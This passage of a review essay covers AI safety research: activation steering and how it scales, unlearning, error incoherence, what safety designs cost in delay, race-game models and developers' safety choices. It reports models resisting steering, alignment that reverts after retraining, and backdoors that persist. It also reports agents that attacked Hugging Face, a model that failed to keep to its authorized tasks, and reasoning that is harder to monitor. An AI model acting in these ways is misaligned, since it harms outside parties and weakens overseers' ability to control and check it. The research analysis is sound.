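Next-token prediction doesn't teach models this order of priority, so developers have to train them to follow it. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. A language model rewrites half of the users' prompts so that they conflict with the developer's instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model being trained for working out which instruction takes priority before it answers.

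It is less clear how much size helps. *IH-Benchmark* surveys earlier tests, which differ in their kinds of constraint, number of priority levels and instruction language rather than in model size. The comparison by Deniz and colleagues suggests that, above about 4 billion parameters, training methods matter more than size for safety properties taken together, including resistance to misuse.

### How a steering vector works

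Steering changes a model's behaviour without an instruction. The most studied method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts with prompts that each have two opposite answers, such as one that flatters the user and one that doesn't. A researcher records the activations at one layer for both answers, h⁺ and h⁻. The steering vector v is the average difference between them:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

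While the model runs, the operator adds a multiple of v to its activation x at that layer:

x′ = x + αv

Suppose the layer has only two activations. For the first prompt, they are (3, 2) with flattery and (1, 1) without, a difference of (2, 1). For the second, they are (5, 4) and (1, 3), a difference of (4, 1). The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (3, 1).

A new prompt produces the activation (1, 1). Steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (−0.5, 0.5). If a high first number leads to flattery, the model should now flatter less. But steering has also changed the second number. If later layers use that number to track the output language, the change may also affect which language the model writes in.

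Unlike steering through Steerling's concept module, CAA works on ordinary models, so researchers can compare its effects across sizes.

### Does steering get weaker as models grow?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the target answer changed. They fitted the largest effect, y, to the number of parameters in billions, x:

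y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models outweighs the added vector. Nearly all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The formula also has three constants fitted to three sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence that the same curve would continue to larger models. Ali and colleagues tested only one behaviour, refusal.

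A more basic problem is that the same vector can be a large change in one model and a small change in another. The vector (3, 1) has a length of about 3.2. Adding it to an activation of length 10 is a 32% change, but adding it to one of length 20 is only a 16% change. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that this percentage varied between 12% and 27% across the Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to size.

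Wu and colleagues first steered these models towards concepts such as Paris in the usual way, without adjusting for the ratio. Steering seemed to get steadily stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the opposite of the trend in Llama 2. They then set the strength as a fraction of each model's typical activation length and used a stricter test. The test required the Paris direction to favour Paris over a control such as Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to favour Tokyo over Paris, and random directions to favour neither.

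The table shows the share of concepts that passed. For the second column, Wu and colleagues picked one layer and strength by hand for all the models. For the third, they chose the layer and strength for each model using some of the concepts, then scored the model on the rest. Because the procedures differ, only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Qwen3 parameters | Fixed layer and strength | Chosen for each model |
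|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Steering seems to collapse in some of the larger models with the fixed settings, but it shows no significant trend with model size when settings are chosen for each model. Wu and colleagues also measured the size of the effect and again found no significant trend, though their interval is consistent with a moderate increase in larger models. Steering still worked in five other models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that steering doesn't stop working as models get larger, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that model size makes no difference.

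Other comparisons disagree in ways that fit this explanation. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), found four papers that compared sizes within a model family, and none showed a clear relationship with size. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the benefits grew with size in Vicuna models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) found that steering for truthfulness worked poorly in models above 7 billion parameters, because larger models increasingly gave answers such as "I have no comments". Adding worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this, and steering then improved truthfulness in models of up to 65 billion parameters.

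Size may affect which concepts an operator can steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers to see whether it already gave the right word. When it did, steering usually worked, but adding an average difference vector did little when the model held the information in a form the output step couldn't decode. In Pythia models, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, but stopped rising after 2.8 billion. Differences in activation length may have affected these results, since Billa describes adding the vector without scaling it to each model's activations.

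### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* covers 500 concepts. Its overall score is a harmonic mean, like the one used in the tests of Steerling, but it combines three ratings: one for the concept, one for how well the answer followed the original request, and one for fluency. The table shows each model's average score across the two layers tested.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
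| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction learned by training) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average difference, as in CAA | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved by half in the larger model, while steering hardly changed. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that steering can become less effective relative to prompting even if it doesn't get worse itself.

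Better training can close part of this gap. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that RePS, a method that learns a steering direction from preferences, beat earlier training methods on four sizes of Gemma and came much closer to matching prompting's performance. On the larger Gemma-3 models, it also suppressed concepts better than those methods did, and it remained effective against prompts designed to get around written instructions. Steering may therefore be most useful where the operator can't rely on the model to obey a prompt.

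### Side effects and failures

Stronger steering usually does more damage to a model's capabilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how far four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could be steered before they lost too much capability. The steered behaviours included flattery, refusal and willingness to accept correction. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that had the most effect while keeping the loss of capability on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested the same setting on new questions.

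With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five. Even the settings that passed sometimes lowered scores on tests that Raj had not used to choose them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several methods and found that none had more effect than its baseline without also having more side effects. Neither result shows whether steering has fewer side effects in larger models, because Raj's models were all about the same size.

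A vector can also work on average and fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that how well steering worked depended mostly on the set of questions about a behaviour, not on the model. On a sizeable share of inputs, steering pushed the model the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) partly explained this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where they found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way. In the two-number example, the differences (2, 1) and (4, 1) point in similar directions, so their average represents both. If the second difference had been (−2, 3), the average would have been (0, 2), which shows no change in the first number even though it changed in both cases.

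### Models that resist steering

A large model may also recover from steering by itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions as it answered a question about probability, it wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

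McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. They also counted only corrections that models stated outright, so they may have missed less explicit ones in the smaller models. Related work suggests training matters a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models could sometimes report that someone had added a steering vector, but only after post-training. DPO could produce this ability, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained much smaller models to report steering. Resistance to steering could protect a model from tampering, but it could equally weaken a safety measure that relies on steering.

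### Making corrections last

Further training is meant to change a model permanently, unlike steering, which stops when the operator removes the vector. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that a model trained to behave well tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it again. The proposed reason is that later training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one, and safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining text. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, and developers normally increase the two together.

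This is consistent with Canale's finding that the effort to correct several faults grew more slowly than model size, because Canale measured the effort needed to reach a target once. A large model could learn a correction quickly and also lose it quickly. Behaviours can also survive for reasons other than size, since Canale's hidden backdoors persisted in both small and large models.

Researchers have also tried to make models forget specific information, which is called unlearning. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models to stop answering questions about particular people. Larger models were better at suppressing those answers, but they kept more of the same information when tested through biographies. The information was therefore harder to erase from larger models, though someone who tested only the questions would conclude the opposite. At every size, facts that appeared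 more often in the pretraining text were harder to remove.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its models learned a set of material through fine-tuning, then had to unlearn it. Before unlearning, the score for repeating the material exactly grew as model size to the power 0.269, so a model ten times as large scored about 1.9 times as high. The score for answering paraphrased questions grew by a factor of only about 1.3. After unlearning, models of different sizes had forgotten the material about equally well, and the larger ones kept more of their general usefulness.

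The difference may arise because recently added material is probably easier to isolate than facts that appeared in many forms in the pretraining data. Most of this evidence also comes from small models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that experiments have largely used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Whether further training can correct a model also depends on whether its mistakes are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme and its collaborators, divide error into two parts:

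error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 8 on one attempt and 14 on another. The average answer is 11, so the squared bias is 1. Each answer is 3 away from the average, so the variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Here it is 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%.

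They sampled at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. On all of them, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, even though they were about equally accurate.

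Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, inconsistency stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Inconsistency here is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and variance from 0.5 to 0.25, total error falls from 1 to 0.375, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%. Bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions, and also in small models trained to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function.

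Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging takes more compute, and it doesn't help when an AI agent has already done something it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks with a clear target. A model can fail an exam question inconsistently and still pursue some other goal consistently. They also warn that their tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. If a developer's training objective differs from what the developer wants, a more capable model may pursue the training objective more accurately. Other errors would then shrink, leaving mostly systematic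 mistakes.

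## How much delay does a given cost imply, and do developers accept it?

Experiments usually report the performance penalty of a safety design as a gap in loss or a multiple of compute. A developer deciding whether to use the design also needs to know how far behind its rivals it would fall. That delay depends on how fast training compute is growing, because a developer who waits will eventually have enough compute to make up the difference.

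### Converting compute into time

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a safety design needs m times as much compute as an ordinary one, it reaches the same capability later by

delay in years = ln(m) / ln(5)

For a twofold penalty, this gives 0.69/1.61, or 0.43 years, which is about five months.

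Better algorithms shorten the delay. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. If the safety design benefits equally, its effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold. The table applies both rates to a twofold penalty and to some of the penalties that researchers have measured.

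| Cost | Compute multiple | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in Steerling-8B's concept module | 1.03 | 1 week | 4 days |
| Gradient masking, effect on general knowledge | 1.05 | 11 days | 1 week |
| Twofold penalty | 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Sparse weights, low estimate | 100 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Sparse weights, high estimate | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

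The first two rows come from small models or cover only part of the penalty, so they probably understate it for a finished product. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the delay from a hundredfold penalty between 2.6 and 3.3 years. Growth may also slow, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. At 2.5-fold a year, a twofold penalty would mean nine months of delay and a hundredfold penalty five years.

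A developer with spare chips could avoid a short delay by using more of them, but not a delay of several years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a safer design needed a thousand times as much computation to perform as well, a run of that size would produce a model about as good as an ordinary one trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

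The last column of the table assumes each new algorithm works equally well for both designs. If new algorithms helped only ordinary models, each year the penalty would triple and the safety design would fall another eight months behind.

A penalty that grows with scale has a similar effect. The design whose loss falls with an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.06 initially needs 18% more compute, which puts it about five weeks behind. After a thousandfold increase in scale, which takes 4.3 years at the current rate, it is about six months behind.

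### How much delay can a developer afford?

Developers who publish their models' weights already compete with less capable models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimated lag depends on how it is measured. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

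A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.7 to 2.6 times. Open-weight developers can tolerate this lag partly because customers can run and modify open-weight models themselves, which they can't do with closed models. A closed developer that fell as far behind would need some other attraction, such as reliability.

The leading closed developers are closer together. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, scored within about two points of one another. That gap represents less than two months of progress and is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. A twofold penalty could therefore push any of these companies out of the leading group, while a 3% penalty would be hard to notice.

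### Why competitors might refuse to pay

The usual competition argument is that safer designs will spread only if they put developers at little disadvantage, because a developer held back by safety measures loses to one who isn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

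Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%.

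A large μ means that differences in ability affect the race much more than the delay from safety does. The two enemies both choose full safety if μ rises to 2 or if their enmity halves. The model therefore supports the competition argument, but how much delay developers will accept depends on the number of rivals and how much they mind losing. If the two enemies learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety.

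The model has only one winner, and safety always slows a team down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost of safety vary with performance. Developers divide their compute between performance and safety:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of a safe outcome. A and B measure how productive the compute is. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety.

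Jensen and colleagues call θ the size of the safety tax, but it measures only the part of the tax that grows with scale. A design that needs a lot of compute for safety at every scale would have a low A, even if θ were zero. Rearranging the equations shows that the compute needed to keep s constant grows as the compute for performance raised to the power θβ/α. If that power is above 1, which is also the threshold in Canale's test, safety takes an increasing share of the total compute.

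The same threshold determines whether cheaper compute makes the race safer. When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that it does if θβ/α is below 1, and that a higher price of compute improves safety only if θβ/α is above 1. Canale's estimates for several faults were below 1, which is mildly encouraging, but those faults were much easier to measure than the risk of a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical examples rather than proving them.

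### The largest delay one lab would accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models delay directly. In the model, three labs go through a dangerous period in which AI increasingly automates AI research, and each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

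If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Labs that set a common pace would accept another month of delay for any cut in H of at least 0.0025. Competing labs would require a cut of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the prize for winning, and the rest from each lab counting only the third of the danger it creates that falls on itself.

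One can use Gan's constants to estimate the longest delay that a single lab would accept for safety. If a new design removed all danger from one lab's models while its two rivals carried on as before, the total hazard would fall by a third, and the lab would accept a delay of up to about 19 months. A hundredfold compute penalty would mean a delay of 2.9 years, so the lab would refuse a design with that penalty even if it were perfectly safe. It would accept a five-month delay if the design cut the overall probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%.

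These figures illustrate the incentives and don't predict what any company would do. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that competing labs would race at an assumed speed. With Gan's lower risk figure of 25%, the same calculation gives a maximum delay of about 17 months, so the limit isn't very sensitive to the risk when the model is fitted this way.

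### What would change the incentives

Liability could make developers give more weight to danger when they decide whether to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which the alignment tax is extra computing and time. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that in this model the leader and the follower expect the same loss from a misaligned system, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Greater danger therefore doesn't make either developer wait longer. If the developer that caused the harm had to pay for it, the loss would no longer cancel out.

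Customer demand can also make safety profitable. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed. In such a market, θ could be close to zero or negative.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build products on another company's language model. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice and damage the agency's reputation. Competition generally leads such companies to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profits. The language model's supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit to its customers. In Tsoy's economic model, minimum standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

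Tsoy's results cover routine errors and exclude catastrophes. They are more relevant to reliability than to whether a developer would pay for an architecture that people can inspect, because customers notice a chatbot's bad advice but can't easily tell whether its developer understands how it works.

Regulation that requires spending on safety could also lead developers to race faster. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which removes part of the benefit. Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has the same weakness because it commits them to controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

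Coordination works better in these models if it binds everyone. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the ideal common pace by itself, its rivals slow only partly, and risk falls 27% as much as it would under a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms race when the hazard is low and slow down together when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can persist, and which one occurs may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes slowing down more likely.

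Each firm also has to know what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if their rivals stop. When they can't observe one another well, each waits for the other to give up first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar incentives on people and found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that developers who are already behind may find a safety tax hardest to accept, though a game with human subjects only loosely resembles decisions inside a company.

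### What developers have done

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a promise to accept delay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, had committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

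Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Gan's model supports only part of this argument. In the model, a single lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. However, Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful.

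The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers saw the change as a broken commitment. The change is strong evidence that a company may not keep a costly promise when its competitors haven't made the same one. It is weaker evidence about whether companies would accept smaller costs, because a pause of unknown length could be far more expensive than a few per cent of extra compute.

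Anthropic has accepted a smaller overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system that screens prompts and answers for dangerous content. It increased the compute needed to run the assistant by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic has used classifiers of this kind since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less compute. It screens every exchange with quick checks, including probes on the model's activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This system used a fortieth of the compute of the researchers' baseline classifier.

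Screening may be easier to accept than an expensive architecture because it doesn't require training a different model. A developer can also remove or improve it later without losing a training run.

OpenAI has accepted actual delays. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. If a two-week pause held up all of a developer's progress, it would cause the same delay as a 6% compute penalty. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized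 tasks in internal tests.

These decisions show that even a leading developer will sometimes accept delays for safety. But OpenAI made them after its systems had caused trouble outside the company, when going ahead could have brought legal and commercial costs. The decisions don't show that it would accept delays for a safer design before anything went wrong. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

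### A forecast about unreadable reasoning

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the leading AI company gives up readable reasoning to gain capability. In March 2027 of the scenario, it lets its model reason in activations instead of text, which the forecasters called "neuralese". They explained that companies had not yet adopted neuralese because it made training less efficient, and guessed that the benefits would outweigh the lost efficiency by about 2027.

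In September 2026, about six months before the date in the scenario, The Information published a disputed report that Astra used recurrent depth. Even if the report was accurate, recurrent depth is a milder change than neuralese, because a looped model still has to write tokens to continue a long calculation. The forecasters correctly predicted that written reasoning would become less informative, though their date was perhaps slightly late. Nobody has shown that a leading company has replaced written reasoning with neuralese.

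The forecast also illustrates a weakness of relying on safety methods that sacrifice little performance. Readable reasoning spread because it improved performance, and developers had little reason to abandon it while the alternatives were less efficient. If an alternative becomes more efficient, developers will have to give up some efficiency to keep the reasoning readable, even though the safety method hasn't changed.

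### Could understanding models speed up scaling?

Some safety researchers worry that interpretability will help developers build more capable models sooner. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, by Mckernon and Shovelain, argues that understanding a model better makes it easier to improve. It cites a report that Anthropic's work on induction heads motivated two papers on improving capabilities, and that the papers' authors confirmed this. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

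Their other main example is the Chinchilla scaling law, which made training more efficient. But Hoffmann and colleagues discovered it by comparing the losses of many models, not by examining how any of them worked. It is evidence that studying models can speed up progress, but it provides little evidence about the kind of interpretability that safety designs aim for.

Even a modest effect would matter. At current rates of growth, an interpretability insight that let developers reach the same capability with 10% less compute would bring that capability forward by about three and a half weeks. Any developer could use a published insight, even without making its models safer. Mckernon and Shovelain therefore suggest favouring research less likely to improve capabilities, such as studying a model's values rather than how it plans, and sometimes limiting who sees the results. They concede that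 companies have commercial reasons to do interpretability research anyway, so safety researchers who avoided it might leave the work to less cautious people.
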